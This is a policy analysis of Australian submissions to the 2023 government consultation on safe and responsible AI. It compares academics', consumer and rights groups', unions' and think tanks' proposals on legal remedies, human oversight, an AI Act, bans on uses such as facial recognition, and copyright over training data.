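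Earlier checks would miss some risks because, as Weatherall and colleagues acknowledged, some become foreseeable only when people know how they will use a model, especially a general-purpose one. They thought nobody in the supply chain for a general-purpose model had enough information or capacity to deal with every risk, so they wanted a way to collect reports of harm from users and pass them to whoever could fix the cause. Google and Microsoft had stressed that customers decide how to use a model. The academics accepted that customers have duties but said responsibility "cannot only sit with the final actor in the chain".

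### Harms without a legal remedy

Weatherall and colleagues gave the government's risk-based approach only qualified support because they thought it would fail unless companies faced consequences for not identifying and reducing their risks. Europe combines risk assessments with strong privacy law and other rights that people can rely on. If Australia copied only the assessments, companies might complete them and change little.

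Academics and research bodies described several ways someone harmed by AI in Australia could end up without a remedy. There may be no law against what happened. Australia has no national human rights act, and only Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have their own. Discrimination law does not protect people from being treated worse because they are poor. Consumer guarantees seem to apply to the company that sells an app but not to the developer of the underlying model. A court may also find that the developer owed no duty of care to someone it had never dealt with.

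Even when a law applies, enforcement may fail. People with privacy or discrimination complaints must usually go first to a regulator, which tries to settle each case by mediation. A settlement may help the person who complained, but it sets no precedent and can leave a faulty system running. Regulators may also reject a complaint about a small loss, even if the same system has caused thousands of small losses. A harmful error can also be hard to prove, because an AI system may make it once and never repeat it.

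Weatherall and colleagues wanted the law to allow class actions and to let individuals, competitors and advocacy groups sue, as conservation groups already could under national environmental law. They also suggested shifting the burden of proof onto a company that had failed to assess its risks properly. They expected lawsuits to remain expensive and rare, but thought the possibility of one would make all companies more careful. This is plausible, but they gave no evidence of how large the effect would be.

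Existing law does sometimes work against a harmful algorithm. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI in Australia’ Submission*, describe the competition regulator's successful case against the hotel-booking site Trivago. The site claimed to help customers find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm favoured booking sites that paid it higher fees. Customers overpaid by $38 million, and Trivago had to pay $44.7 million in penalties. This loss was large, and a national regulator chose to pursue it and could prove it, whereas the ADM+S argument is mainly about losses that are small, scattered or hard to reproduce.

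UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), written by legal scholars at the University of New South Wales with a research group from its business school, gives the most precise account of a gap in a particular law, in this case discrimination law. An employer can delete applicants' sex from its hiring data to avoid an accusation of treating women differently. Its hiring software may still favour men, for example by marking people down for career breaks, and the employer cannot easily test for this without the deleted information. If a woman then claims indirect discrimination, the employer may answer that it was reasonable to rely on a generally useful tool.

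The Hub wanted discrimination law to specify the testing required for any decision about people that relies on inferences from data, whether or not the software counts as AI. This would partly address the Business Council's complaint that companies cannot both test for bias and hold less sensitive information, but privacy law would also have to allow the testing.

Consumer law has a similar gap. It prohibits misleading conduct, but a website can manipulate people without misleading them, for instance by making a subscription tedious to cancel. UNSW Allens Hub warned that machine learning lets companies test such designs faster and tailor them to small groups of customers. It also cited evidence that insurers in Europe, Britain and the United States had set prices partly by estimating how high a price each customer would tolerate. It noted that Australia had no general ban on unfair trading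 practices that could cover such conduct.

### When human oversight hides a fault

The government's draft tiers relied on human oversight, often called a "human in the loop", in which a person checks or approves what the software produces. Google supported it for high-risk practices, and the Australian Government reported that some submitters wanted it to be compulsory where AI makes critical decisions. Weatherall and colleagues were much more sceptical because they thought a human in the loop often reassures people without improving decisions.

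The kidney software shows how oversight can hide a fault. If a doctor approves every result, a patient who misses a test will probably complain about the doctor. An investigator can then review the doctor's decision without looking at the training data. The doctor also sees one patient at a time, so a pattern of errors among remote patients may look like a few unlucky cases.

Human oversight can also increase the danger. A satellite avoiding debris may not have time to wait for someone on Earth to approve the manoeuvre, and Weatherall and colleagues thought careful testing would do more good there. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 tax case, a majority of the court held that there is no reviewable decision without a human mental process. Weatherall and colleagues said this lets an authority disown what its computer has told someone, on the grounds that nobody had made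 a decision.

They read Robodebt in the same way. The Royal Commission traced the scheme's failure to a policy of making welfare recipients disprove their debts, which a human check would not have changed. Many critics instead blamed the lack of human checks, which let politicians present the failure as a technical mistake. Davis and colleagues put more weight on how officials and technology interacted. On either account, a rule that only required an official to approve each debt would have been weak protection.

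Weatherall and colleagues wanted regulators to ask whether human oversight works in a particular setting, though they did not claim that machines decide better alone. They noted that an earlier European draft had required developers to specify measures to guide the people overseeing their systems.

### Whether AI is the right thing to regulate

Several academics thought the government was wrong to focus on AI. UNSW Allens Hub argued that defining and regulating a technology makes sense only when the harm comes from that technology. In the case of human cloning, for example, Australia prohibited particular laboratory techniques rather than human clones, which would have included identical twins. Bias, misinformation and unexplained decisions are different because ordinary statistics, simple programs and people can also produce them.

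Weatherall and colleagues agreed, and added that strict rules applying only to AI would give companies a reason to say their software isn't AI. They said experience with a New South Wales government framework already suggested this. An AI law would not have covered Robodebt, because it used basic, decades-old technology. Both groups cite the same 2013 article by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, so their agreement is not completely independent.

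These academics called for reforming existing law and extending it to harmful systems that an AI Act would miss, using much the same argument the Business Council had used to defend that law.

The argument is hard to reconcile with their own account of harm by stages. Duties to check training data or record the energy used in training regulate a technology, because they apply only to trained systems. *Regulation of (generative) AI requires continuous oversight* (Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung 2023) avoids this problem by proposing rules for particular applications as well as conditions on the use of an underlying technology, without restricting research. Greenleaf and Mowbray co-founded AustLII, a free online library of Australian law, and began building legal AI systems in the 1980s. Chung, now AustLII's executive director, joined that work in 1995. Under their proposal, the law might prohibit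 facial recognition at public events and require anyone developing the technology to avoid unlawful discrimination, but still allow universities to study it. They would also widen the definition of AI to include conventional programs that achieve similar results.

### An AI Act and who would oversee it

The table compares the four groups' main proposals.

| Group | General AI statute | Bans | Oversight |
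|---|---|---|---|
| ADM+S (Weatherall and colleagues) | No position; reform many existing laws and add duties before release | Public discussion first | A central body attached to a powerful ministry |
| UTS Human Technology Institute (Davis and colleagues) | Yes, a framework Act | High-risk facial recognition, with exceptions | An independent AI Commissioner |
| UNSW Allens Hub | No; amend existing laws | Decisions to use lethal force; AI in place of judges and juries | Better coordination, and an ombuds for private-sector AI |
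| AustLII (Greenleaf and colleagues) | Yes, an AI Framework Act | A tier for unacceptable risks | An expert AI Board |

Davis and colleagues wrote for the Human Technology Institute, whose categories of harm the Tech Council used. They thought business and government had relied too much on ethical guidance that did little to change behaviour. They wanted the government to start by going back over earlier reviews of privacy, human rights and digital platforms, because it had not responded to most of the recommendations. They said the government should then look for gaps in the law where AI posed an especially serious risk, and fill them with technology-neutral law where possible. They also proposed an AI Act to support this work and give Australians protection equal to that of Europeans, without copying the European text.

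Greenleaf and colleagues proposed a more detailed Act with four tiers of risk and ten guiding principles. Any later AI rule would have to follow the principles unless the government could justify an exception. Organisations would have to report their higher-risk uses of AI, much as large companies report on modern slavery. The Business Council had suggested the same reporting model but wanted the government to encourage it rather than require it. Greenleaf and colleagues also wanted Australia to stay as close to European law as possible.

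Weatherall and colleagues thought the European system would be hard to import because it depends on private bodies that certify products against technical standards, and Australia has no comparable network. They referred the government to a separate submission on this subject by Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology, and other ADM+S researchers. They also doubted that even Europe's more developed system would adapt easily to AI.

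UNSW Allens Hub opposed a general AI law and preferred a Swiss proposal for selective changes to existing laws. Several technology companies wanted something similar, and Google is the main outside funder of the business school group that helped write the submission. But the Hub also asked for much stricter privacy law, including a right for individuals to sue and limits on requiring customers to consent to extra uses of their data. These rules would be inconvenient for Google, so there is little reason to dismiss the Hub's position as the industry's.

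The groups also disagreed about who should be in charge. Davis and colleagues at the Human Technology Institute wanted an AI Commissioner to advise the government and regulators and to publish guidance. Greenleaf and colleagues wanted a board of no more than ten members, including regulators and technical experts, with a report due every six months and the power to demand information. Weatherall and colleagues at ADM+S warned against relying only on an independent officer or advisory body, which can create "an appearance of 'doing something'" without the power to change anything. The Tech Council, an industry group, had also asked for an expert body to advise regulators, so its position was closer to the Human Technology Institute's than ADM+S's was.

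Weatherall and colleagues also wanted the government to consult Australia's learned academies more regularly. These national bodies of leading scholars include the Academy of Science and the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE). Their joint council had published the generative AI report that the government released with its discussion paper. Jean Burgess and Julian Thomas wrote that report with two others and also contributed to the ADM+S submission. The government cited both documents in its interim response, so its account of the harms may reflect the views of ADM+S researchers more than those of other academics.

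These four groups are a small part of the 66 research bodies, universities and think tanks whose submissions the government published. Legal scholars led most of the four groups' work, and engineers or medical researchers might have put less weight on gaps in the law. The four disagreed, and not all those that wanted new legal duties wanted an AI Act. This qualifies the government's summary that academics were more likely than industry to want new laws or an AI Act.

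### Finding out where automated systems are in use

Greenleaf and colleagues doubted the government's premise that Australians were slow to adopt AI, because so many companies and agencies already seemed to be using automated decision-making. Their proposed Act would have required the government to measure the use of automated decision-making and other AI systems across the public and private sectors within six months. They thought this mattered more than looking for commercial opportunities, which businesses could find for themselves.

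Davis and colleagues also reported that few senior executives fully understood how much their companies relied on AI, partly because suppliers build it into other software and employees use it without telling managers. Weatherall and colleagues said government leaders might have a limited sense of how much their own agencies had automated, and suggested public registers. Without a survey, the government had to choose its priorities partly by guesswork, although a survey would not itself have prevented any harm.

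### Which uses to ban

Davis and colleagues had the most developed proposal, a model law on facial recognition that their institute had published in 2022. Anyone developing or using the technology would first have to assess its effects. Uses assessed as high-risk would be illegal, with exceptions for academic research, for some law enforcement and national security purposes, and for uses the regulator considered justified under human rights law, such as a tool that helps blind people read others' emotions. Much of the law's effect would depend on how widely the police could use their exception. An insurer that wanted to read a customer's mood during a service call, as Insurtech Australia had suggested, would have to complete the assessment first.

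UNSW Allens Hub proposed banning or strictly limiting AI as the main decision-maker wherever a process would otherwise need careful human judgement and a mistake could seriously harm people or burden their human rights. Its examples were lethal force by the police or military, and formal legal disputes, which it wanted human judges and juries to keep deciding. Only the military example was outside the consultation's scope.

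Weatherall and colleagues at ADM+S were at least as worried about some of these technologies but did not ask for any particular ban. They discussed mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and systems that try to read or influence people's mental states, and said social scoring threatened "particularly acute social harm". But they thought a wide cross-section of the public should help decide the limits, and that consultations like this one attracted mostly experts. Counting only requests for bans would therefore miss their concerns.

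### Trust and trustworthiness

When the government asked how to increase trust so that more people would use AI, UNSW Allens Hub rejected that aim. It wanted people to remain sceptical enough to protect their privacy and challenge unlawful decisions, and wanted the government to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. It proposed that the government become a "model user" of AI, bound by standards of conduct like those it already follows in court cases. People could complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman if an agency did not meet the standards.

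Weatherall and colleagues also warned that explanations can make people trust an automated system too much. They cite a study of data scientists, which is only indirect evidence about the public, but it is worrying if even specialists trust explanations too much.

Davis and colleagues were more comfortable with the government's aim. They cited a survey in which 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems from business or government and 35% thought current safeguards were adequate. They argued that clear laws and accessible remedies would make AI more trustworthy and so raise public confidence. The survey also found that Australians preferred government regulation to industry self-regulation, but it could not show whether new laws would lead more people to use AI.

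## What consumer groups, rights groups and think tanks asked the government to regulate

Consumer and rights groups wrote mainly about people whom automated systems had already harmed, such as welfare recipients who received false debts and suspects whom facial recognition had wrongly identified. These groups, and the think tanks whose submissions are available, argued that voluntary promises had not prevented these harms and that Australia needed binding rules. Like the academics, these organisations were divided over an AI Act. CHOICE, Digital Rights Watch and the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted one, while Electronic Frontiers Australia thought the government should enforce existing laws.

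### Why they had given up on voluntary codes

The most detailed evidence is in *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) by Reset.Tech Australia, a think tank concerned with digital threats to democracy. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, companies draft codes of practice and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, decides whether to accept them. The Commissioner sent back the first drafts because they did not protect the community adequately. On the second attempt, the Commissioner accepted six codes and began writing replacements for the two it rejected. A separate code on misinformation was voluntary, and only eight companies had signed it. Telegram and BitChute, both known channels for disinformation, had not.

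Reset.Tech concluded that such codes protected people no better than having no regulation. This is too strong, because the process eventually produced six codes that the regulator would accept. The evidence also concerns social media rather than AI. But Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed the misinformation code and were leading AI companies, so their record is relevant.

Reset.Tech also disputed that codes are easier on business than regulation. Companies that draft their own rules have to consult vulnerable communities, negotiate with the regulator and sometimes start again. Small companies rarely have staff who can do this, so they depend on large platforms to lead the drafting. The business groups that warned about the cost of legislation had not counted the cost of drafting codes.

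Digital Rights Watch (2023), a charity, argued in its submission *Safe and Responsible AI* that Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles gave organisations too little detail about how to follow them. It cited research in which codes of ethics had little effect on how engineers built AI systems.

In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia: Discussion Paper*, CHOICE (2023) gave the example of Uber, which it said had knowingly broken the law when it launched in Australia. That is a reason to distrust technology companies, but the rules Uber broke were binding, so the example supports strong enforcement more than it shows that voluntary codes fail.

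### Consumer groups

CHOICE, Australia's leading consumer advocacy group, raised the harms of biased algorithms, AI-assisted scams, misinformation, and chatbots that encourage harmful behaviour. An American eating disorder helpline, for example, withdrew a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. In CHOICE's June 2023 survey of 1,087 households, 71% of consumers were concerned about their data being used in automated decisions.

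CHOICE wanted an AI Act covering the whole economy, with restrictions and bans for high-risk uses. The Act would require AI systems to be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. Transparency would include telling consumers when and how a product uses AI and letting them give or withdraw consent. Accountability would include compensating people who are harmed. Google, Meta and OpenAI preferred separate rules for each sector. CHOICE thought this would leave gaps in newer industries and encourage companies to design products that fall outside every sector's rules.

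An AI Commissioner would enforce the Act. Several submitters proposed an official with this or a similar title but gave the role different duties. The Human Technology Institute's commissioner would mainly advise and publish guidance. CHOICE's commissioner would investigate companies, seek civil and criminal penalties, and keep a public register with details of the impact assessments for high-risk systems. It could also intervene when a system was causing harm, much as the financial regulator can temporarily ban a financial product likely to cause consumers significant detriment.

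CHOICE also wanted a digital ombudsman to decide complaints. Someone treated unfairly by an online service may not know whether the company breached privacy, consumer or human rights law, and so may not know which regulator to contact. The ombudsman would take the complaint and pass it on where necessary.

The Consumer Policy Research Centre, a consumer think tank funded by the Victorian Government, described a harm that this system could miss without other reforms. In its submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a hypothetical supermarket uses AI to set a different price for each customer, based on how they use its website and on data it buys about their other online behaviour. People on very low incomes who rarely shop online end up paying more for essential items, and the centre said this would be legal.

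Suppose the software adds $4 to the weekly bill of 10,000 such customers. The supermarket gains about $2 million a year, while each customer loses about $200. Customers can't see what other people pay, so they may never find out. Those who do are unlikely to sue over such a small amount, and discrimination law does not cover poverty.

The Consumer Policy Research Centre proposed several reforms that would work together in a case like this. A ban on unfair trading would make the pricing illegal, and privacy reform would restrict the data the supermarket could buy and use. A labelling duty would require the supermarket to tell customers that AI was involved, and a better-funded regulator could examine the software without waiting for a complaint. The centre noted that the US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI under a 1930s ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so a general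 law can apply to technology developed long after it was written.

The centre also wanted companies to have a general duty to sell only safe products and services. Australia instead relied on mandatory standards for particular products, which could take years to write. Safety campaigners were warning in 2012 that button batteries were dangerous to small children, but the mandatory standards took effect only in 2022. A standard for a particular kind of AI system could be obsolete by the time it took effect. A general duty would avoid the delay, though companies would be less certain about what counts as safe.

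### Digital rights groups

Digital Rights Watch grouped the harms by how they reach people. Facial recognition had led police to arrest the wrong person at least three times. Predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it, could subject whole groups to racial profiling. Other systems allocate things unfairly, as Apple allegedly did in 2019 when it offered a woman a lower credit limit than a man with a similar credit rating. Others reproduce stereotypes, such as language software that associates men with programming and women with housework.

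All these examples came from overseas, so they show that the harms are real but not how common they were in Australia. Digital Rights Watch argued that a decade of foreign cases was reason enough to act, and urged the government not to let speculation about the far future distract it from those cases.

Its first recommendation was a federal Human Rights Act, which would give people a way to challenge harmful decisions whether or not an AI system had made them. It also called for an AI Act similar to the European one, privacy reform, and rights to opt out of automated decisions, have them reviewed and have them explained plainly. Privacy law can limit what companies gain from misusing data. For example, American regulators proposed to stop Ring, Amazon's home camera business, from profiting from data it had collected unlawfully.

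Business groups had argued that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. Digital Rights Watch responded by comparing AI to cars. The law sets safety standards for cars and also prohibits drunk driving, because both faulty brakes and dangerous driving can cause accidents. The comparison is persuasive for faults that users cannot fix, such as biased training data.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a membership organisation founded in 1994 to defend civil liberties online, also wanted enforceable human rights but thought laws specific to AI were probably unnecessary. Like the ADM+S researchers, it noted that a law limited to AI would not have covered Robodebt. Its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), is dated 13 August, nine days after the consultation closed, so the government may not have counted it.

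The Business Council and Electronic Frontiers Australia would be grouped together in a tally of submitters who opposed an AI Act, but they wanted very different approaches to regulation. The Business Council wanted to limit new obligations and have regulators start with guidance. Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted much more enforcement, including many more lawsuits against companies and governments. It wanted individuals and groups to be able to sue so that regulators could concentrate on the most serious and widespread cases.

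Electronic Frontiers Australia's most distinctive proposals concerned the government's own use of automated systems. Officials often take risks with these systems because the government keeps the savings while other people bear the losses. The organisation wanted the government to compensate anyone harmed by its failure to automate safely, without making them fight a long court case first. It also wanted exemplary damages, which are extra payments meant to punish. If an agency wrongly claimed $2,000 from a welfare recipient, ordinary compensation might return the money and cover any resulting harm, while exemplary damages would make the error cost the agency more than it had hoped to save. Taxpayers would ultimately pay, however, and the organisation did not explain how the officials responsible would bear any of the cost.

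It also wanted private contractors doing government work to follow the same rules as the government. Otherwise an agency could avoid its obligations by outsourcing the system.

### The Australian Human Rights Commission

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has the longest list of harms. It makes more than 40 recommendations, on subjects including privacy, chatbots, deepfakes, employment, the environment and devices that read brain activity. The Commission is a public body and might be grouped with government, but its requests were close to those of the rights groups.

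The Commission's chatbot examples involved young and vulnerable users. In one, researchers posing as a 13-year-old got advice from Snapchat's chatbot about having sex for the first time with a 31-year-old. The Commission wanted prolonged testing of consumer chatbots and specific rules to prevent harmful responses. The main business groups said much less about this kind of harm, in which the output itself hurts the user and there is no decision to appeal.

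As an example of discrimination, the Commission described software that many American hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. The software learned from past healthcare spending. Black patients had less money to spend, so the software wrongly treated them as needing less care than white patients. Adding more spending records would not have corrected this, because the records measured what patients could afford, not how ill they were. Electronic Frontiers Australia made the same point about prisons. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are about 3% of the population but nearly a third of prisoners, so software trained on complete and accurate prison records would still learn from that imbalance. The ADM+S researchers wanted a duty to check data quality, but it would prevent this kind of harm only if it also covered whether the data measure the right thing.

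The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted an AI Act to deal with risks that existing law could not cover even after reform. It also wanted an independent AI Safety Commissioner to advise, monitor and build expertise. Unlike the commissioner CHOICE proposed, this one would not prosecute companies.

The Commission was most specific about automated decisions. It wanted government and companies to tell people when AI had materially affected a decision about their rights. It said government should not use AI for an administrative decision if it could not give reasons for the result, and that the person affected should be able to appeal to an independent tribunal. It also wanted the law to state that "decision" includes automated ones, which would help with the problem the academics found in the *Pintarich* tax case.

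Two of its proposals would make it harder for a company to blame its software. The first would presume that a company is liable for its decisions, including automated ones, unless it proved otherwise. Under the second, if a company's technology prevented it from obeying a court order for information about a decision, the court could draw a conclusion against the company. For example, a lender that could not explain why its software had rejected a woman's application might find it harder to defend a discrimination claim. This would give companies a reason to avoid systems they cannot explain.

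The Commission was more cautious about misinformation. It wanted a permanent government taskforce and compulsory reporting by social media companies, but warned that no single body should decide what is true. A rule against misinformation could restrict lawful speech, which might violate a human right.

Women With Disabilities Australia (WWDA, 2023) made 16 recommendations about the opportunities and risks of AI, public understanding of it, and its responsible use in the public services that many people with disability rely on.

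### Unions

The media and entertainment union MEAA (2023) told the consultation that generative AI threatened its members' work, income, rights and creative agency, and asked for urgent regulation. Both MEAA and creators' organisations were concerned about the use of creators' work to train AI.

A search found no 2023 submission from the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, though the consultation did not cover the labour market. When a Senate committee examined AI in 2024, the ACTU complained of constant surveillance at work, hiring and firing by algorithm, discrimination and the theft of creative work. The ACTU's *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* reports that the committee agreed AI systems affecting people's rights at work are high-risk.

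The ACTU's *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* later proposed a remedy that the consumer and rights groups had not developed. Employers would have to consult staff before introducing AI and make agreements with them about job security, retraining and privacy. This would give workers some influence before a system arrived, whereas a right to reasons helps only after a decision.

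In 2023, the Human Rights Commission made the main case for protecting workers. It noted that the tribunal that hears unfair dismissal claims must consider whether an employer had a valid reason, told the worker what it was and gave them a chance to respond. An employer that relies on software it cannot explain may be unable to do any of this. The Commission said businesses should not use AI to help dismiss people unless the AI could supply genuine reasons.

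### Think tanks

Reset.Tech argued that harmful AI content results from a few companies' control of the market and of huge collections of personal data. It therefore thought privacy and competition law would do more to reduce the harm than content rules, and that it would be a mistake for the government to treat AI mainly as a source of harmful content.

The Human Rights Commission described how this can happen on social media, though Reset.Tech did not explain each step. A platform earns more from advertising when people stay longer. It collects data on what holds their attention, which often leads its algorithms to favour sensational or extreme material. Limits on data collection might change this incentive in a way that removing a false post does not.

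The argument is less convincing for some other harms, such as deepfakes. According to the Commission, most deepfakes are pornographic, and the software needs only a few photographs or recordings of a person. Someone who makes one of a former partner doesn't need a platform's data or market power. Stronger competition law would not stop them, so a rule against making such deepfakes is still necessary.

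Reset.Tech also wanted the government to consider children's best interests in every rule, because companies and agencies start collecting data about children before birth and may use it for decades. It described a Dutch system that used ethnicity to flag families receiving child support payments. The authorities wrongly stopped payments to many Black families and families with dual nationality, and Reset.Tech linked the scandal to more than 2,000 children being taken into care. A public agency caused this harm, which is another reason to doubt that corporate power explains most of the problem.

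The Australia Institute, an independent think tank in Canberra, focused on where companies get their data. In *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability*, Guiao (2023) wrote for the institute that the largest AI products were privately owned "black boxes" trained on public posts, books and possibly sensitive personal information, often without the knowledge of the people concerned. Guiao wanted companies to disclose which datasets they used and where they got them, and to pay the data's owners.

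Disclosure would help people enforce other rules, because an author or a patient cannot complain about the use of their work or records without knowing about it. But it does not stop a company from using the data, so Guiao also wanted the Privacy Act to cover AI explicitly and to limit companies to the data they need and the purpose they collected it for. Someone who opens an email account, for instance, would not expect the company to train AI on their messages.

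Guiao also warned of industry influence over the bodies that advise on AI. The National AI Centre, run by CSIRO, was promoting models of AI governance across the country while receiving support from a $1 billion Google programme. Guiao wanted independent oversight of such bodies' work. The concern is reasonable, but Guiao gave no example of Google changing the centre's advice.

These think tanks represent only part of the political spectrum. A search by name finds no submission from the Institute of Public Affairs, which favours free markets, or the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which works on defence and security. Either could have submitted privately, and the government had excluded national security from the consultation. In the available record, business groups made most of the arguments for limited regulation.

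### Which uses to prohibit

Even the top tier of the government's draft allowed a company to proceed if it met the conditions. Digital Rights Watch, Electronic Frontiers Australia and Reset.Tech wanted another category for uses that the law should prohibit. CHOICE also supported bans on certain harmful uses.

Electronic Frontiers Australia took its list of proposed bans from the draft European AI Act. The list covered harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with some exceptions, police use of real-time facial recognition on crowds. The government had asked how such bans might affect trade. The organisation found this question offensive and compared it to asking whether a ban on the mass imprisonment of politicians would hurt the technology sector. In its view, social scoring is incompatible with liberal democracy, so the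 commercial value of the practice is irrelevant. Insurtech Australia opposed a complete ban, partly because insurers might one day find social scoring useful.

The list does not fit easily with Electronic Frontiers Australia's preference for technology-neutral laws, because the European bans apply only to AI systems. A government could do much the same harm by scoring its citizens with a spreadsheet. The organisation could have avoided the inconsistency by asking for a ban on social scoring by any method.

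The groups disagreed most about facial recognition. One-to-one systems check a face against a single record, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many systems search for a match among many people. Digital Rights Watch wanted strict limits on one-to-one systems and a ban on one-to-many systems that enable real-time or mass surveillance. The organisation's own summary, *Submission* (Floreani 2023), described the ban more broadly, as covering any one-to-many facial recognition.

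The difference matters because one-to-many searches can also do good. The Australian Human Rights Commission reported that police in Delhi used the technology in 2018 to reunite nearly 3,000 missing children with their parents in four days. In 2020, the Indian government used it to help arrest people protesting against a citizenship law. Floreani's wording would prohibit both uses. The narrower wording might allow police to search photographs of missing children while prohibiting cameras that scan a crowd, but police would then have a system they could later use against protesters.

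The Commission preferred a moratorium. Governments would stop using facial recognition and other biometric technology, and stop others from using it, for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect or where the risk to human rights was high, as in policing. The moratorium would end when Parliament passed a specific law with safeguards. Using the technology to unlock a phone would remain legal. Such a moratorium might have delayed the Delhi search, so even a temporary ban can have a serious downside.

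The Australia Institute also proposed a moratorium, to begin only after the government had drawn up a register of risks. Guiao suggested that the register might include political manipulation with deepfakes, social scoring and automated weapons.

The Consumer Policy Research Centre wanted the regulator to be able to pause or ban harmful uses of data without waiting for Parliament to act. When the privacy regulator began investigating facial recognition at Bunnings and Kmart stores, it could not order an immediate pause. Under the centre's proposal, it could have paused the use of facial recognition during the investigation. But the proposal would also have given the regulator considerable power over businesses not yet shown to have broken the law.

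### Whether the lists gave regulators an order of priority

A regulator with limited staff could fairly object that these submissions asked it to do too much at once. The Human Rights Commission's list runs from Robodebt, which had already harmed many people, to virtual worlds and experiments in which scientists implanted false memories in mice. A regulator that gave all these harms equal priority might not prevent any of them well. Atlassian, by contrast, proposed ranking harms by urgency and by whether existing law covered them.

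The groups offered ways to choose, though they rarely presented them as an answer to this objection. The Consumer Policy Research Centre ranked reforms rather than harms. It wanted the government to start with economy-wide protections, such as the ban on unfair trading, privacy reform and money for regulators, because they would apply to many harms, including some that nobody had yet identified. It warned that special rules for AI without these protections would confuse consumers and let dishonest businesses choose the weakest set of rules. Parliament could follow this order when legislating, but a regulator enforcing the new laws would still have to decide which cases to take.

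Digital Rights Watch proposed criteria for assessing each system's risk. The risk would be higher if the system used sensitive information, made decisions about vulnerable people or worked in a critical sector, such as healthcare, welfare, housing, insurance, employment, education, politics or the legal system. These criteria easily separate hiring software from a spam filter, but they are much less helpful for choosing between hiring software and predictive policing, since both would rate as high-risk.

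Electronic Frontiers Australia suggested looking at a system's speed, scope and scale. Biased software used by many employers could reject thousands of job applicants in a day, far more than the dozens a biased manager may reject in a year. The organisation would also tolerate less risk from a system whose workings nobody can inspect. These criteria would help a regulator choose between two serious harms if it knew how many people each system affected. It often would not know this without the registers or surveys of AI use that some academics wanted.

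The Human Rights Commission limited several of its strictest proposals to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. If facial recognition fails to unlock a phone, the owner is annoyed, but if it wrongly identifies a suspect, an innocent person may go to prison. This threshold is less well suited to misinformation or environmental damage, which spread smaller harms across many people.

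Another answer from the groups was to make remedies depend less on the regulator's choice of which harms to pursue. Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted individuals and groups to be able to sue, and CHOICE wanted a digital ombudsman to take complaints. Either could provide a remedy for a harm low on the regulator's list. This is probably the best reply to the objection, although it requires victims to know that an automated system has harmed them.

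The Consumer Policy Research Centre and Reset.Tech both opposed letting companies decide which tier their own systems belonged in, since companies would have an incentive to rate them as low-risk. Reset.Tech wanted regulators or legislators to write the criteria, and wanted outside review to cover systems below the top tier as well.

In September 2024, the government proposed general principles for identifying high-risk AI. In its response, the Australian Human Rights Commission asked for a list of examples, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, to make the principles easier to apply. CHOICE wanted all general-purpose AI to count as high-risk. That would impose duties on developers before anyone knew how customers would use a model, but it would also put very different products in the same tier and give a regulator less help in choosing between them.

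| Harm | Preferred remedy | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or biased AI products | An AI Act, enforced by a commissioner who can seek penalties and intervene in the market | CHOICE |
| Online harms with no clear place to complain | A digital ombudsman | CHOICE |
| Unfair personalised pricing | A ban on unfair trading and stronger privacy law | Consumer Policy Research Centre |
| Mass surveillance by facial recognition | A ban on one-to-many systems that enable it | Digital Rights Watch |
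| Wrongful decisions by government systems | Compensation and exemplary damages | Electronic Frontiers Australia |
| Automated decisions that nobody can explain | Rights to notice, reasons and appeal, with a presumption that companies are liable | Australian Human Rights Commission |
| Harmful chatbot responses | Testing and specific rules for consumer chatbots | Australian Human Rights Commission |
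| Threats to creative workers' income and rights | Urgent regulation | MEAA |
| Online harms driven by data collection and market power | Privacy and competition law, with no reliance on voluntary codes | Reset.Tech |
| Secret or unauthorised use of training data | Compulsory disclosure and stronger privacy law | Guiao, for the Australia Institute |

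## The dispute over training AI on copyrighted work

Creators' organisations told the 2023 consultation that AI developers were copying books, songs and pictures without permission or payment. Google asked the government to make such copying legal. On most other subjects the groups disagreed about how to prevent a harm, but here they disagreed about whether to allow the copying that creators complained about. The usual positions on legislation were also reversed. Google and the Communications Alliance wanted Parliament to change the law, while creators mostly defended the existing law.

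The government excluded intellectual property from the consultation, and none of the consultation questions mentioned copyright. But the discussion paper listed copyright among the general laws most relevant to AI, as Copyright Agency's *Department of Industry seeking views on AI* (2023) told the agency's members.

### What copyright law allows

Creators in Australia have the exclusive right to copy, publish, communicate and publicly perform their work. They don't have to register it, as York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context* explains. Anyone else needs permission or a legal exception to copy a substantial part of a work.

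To train a language model, a developer first copies an enormous amount of text. Software then goes through the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting which words come next. The finished model is not a collection of these texts, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from them. Developers see the copying as a technical step towards finding patterns across millions of works, but the initial copies alone are enough to create a problem under copyright law.

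Australia's main copyright exceptions are for "fair dealing", which covers fair copying for a short list of purposes, such as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Training a commercial AI model is not on the list. American "fair use" has no fixed list. A court considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the work's market. A critic who quotes a few lines of a novel could probably rely on either system, but a company that copies the whole novel to train a model has at least an argument in an American court and very little in an Australian one. Mallesons' *Creators first* (2025) discusses the Australian Law Reform Commission's 2013 proposal to adopt fair use, which Parliament has not enacted.

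Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large datasets. A broad copyright exception for it would let AI developers copy works for training without asking or paying. A narrower exception would add text and data mining to the list of fair dealing purposes, so a court could still decide that a particular use was unfair.

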